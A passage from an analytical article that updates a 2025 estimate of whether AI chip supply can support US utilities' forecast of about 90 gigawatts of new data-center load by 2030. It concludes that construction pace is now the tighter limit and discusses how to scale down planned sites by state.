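Those chips could support only 63 gigawatts of new data centers worldwide, so meeting the American forecasts would take 90% of the chips. The consultants thought the United States would get less than half, enough for about 31 gigawatts. They concluded that the utilities' forecasts were too high.

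The logic is sound, but several of the numbers are now out of date.

| Input | July 2025 calculation | Updated figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in American forecasts to 2030 | 57 gigawatts, part of the country | 90 gigawatts, whole country |
| Power per new chip, with overhead | 1.5 to 1.75 kilowatts | 3.6 to 5.1 kilowatts |
| New capacity that chips can support worldwide | 63 gigawatts in six years | About 20 to 34 gigawatts in 2026 alone |
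| American share | Under 50% | 50% to 78% |

The 90 gigawatt figure comes from the consultancy Grid Strategies. The Institute for Energy Research reports that this is the data center share of the 166 gigawatts of peak growth that utilities expect. Independent analysts expect about 65 gigawatts, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*. The figure for power per chip is for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system and includes Epoch AI's allowances for cooling and other equipment.

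The estimate for 2026 is rougher. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts. If that covers only the chips, servers and cooling would bring it to between 21 and 24. By December, Epoch AI's sites had 20.4 gigawatts and 46% of the world's AI computing. If they also had 46% of the power, the world total was about 44 gigawatts, but it could be anywhere from 26 to 68 because the 46% could be as low as 30% or as high as 79%. With a total of 44, the increase over the year was about 20 gigawatts, or up to 34 if January's figure already included servers and cooling.

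The American share is uncertain too. London Economics International relied partly on Nvidia's accounts, which show that 53% of revenue in fiscal 2025 came from foreign customers. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* gives the United States 77.6% of the computing in an Epoch AI database of chip clusters. That share is probably too high, because the database relies on owners' disclosures and has usable locations for only 482 of its 786 clusters.

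To support 90 gigawatts in the United States, the world would need:

90 ÷ 77.6% = 116 gigawatts

90 ÷ 50% = 180 gigawatts

That averages 23 to 36 gigawatts a year over the five years from 2026 to 2030, close to the estimated pace in 2026. Chip supply therefore no longer rules out the utilities' total. It is also less of a limit than these figures suggest, because some of the 90 gigawatts will be for ordinary cloud computing, which doesn't need AI chips.

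The projects announced on Aterio's list would be much harder to supply. They would add about 390 gigawatts in the same five years, so the world would need 500 to 780 gigawatts. To reach that, annual additions would have to grow by 55% to 115% every year until 2030.

Construction now seems a tighter limit than chips. By SynMax's count, American developers added about 11 gigawatts in 2025 and were likely to add 10 in 2026. At that rate they would add only 50 to 55 gigawatts in five years. To meet the utilities' forecast, they would have to add about 20 a year from 2027, twice the recent pace.

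### A smaller total with the same ranking

A forecaster who accepted 90 gigawatts as the limit could shrink every planned site on Aterio's list to 23% of its size. This would make the national total believable but leave the ranking of states by planned growth unchanged, with Texas first. If the list overstated Utah's share, the scaled-down forecast would overstate it by the same amount.

Shortages don't affect every site equally. Suppose companies plan one-gigawatt campuses in Texas, Georgia and Utah but can get chips for only one. A forecast that shrinks all three equally would put about 333 megawatts in each state, which gives the correct total even though the full gigawatt would be in one state. Satellite images could help if one campus has a roof and the others are still fields. Before construction starts, a forecaster would have to weight the sites by how far each has advanced, as some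 utilities do with contracts.

Applying the chip limit to each company separately could change the ranking of states. If a company plans 10 gigawatts of data centers and will probably get chips for only four, the states with most of its planned sites should lose the most capacity. Epoch AI estimates which companies own which chips, so a forecaster could try this for the next year or two. But companies also rent space to one another, so a site that one company can't fill may go to another with spare chips.
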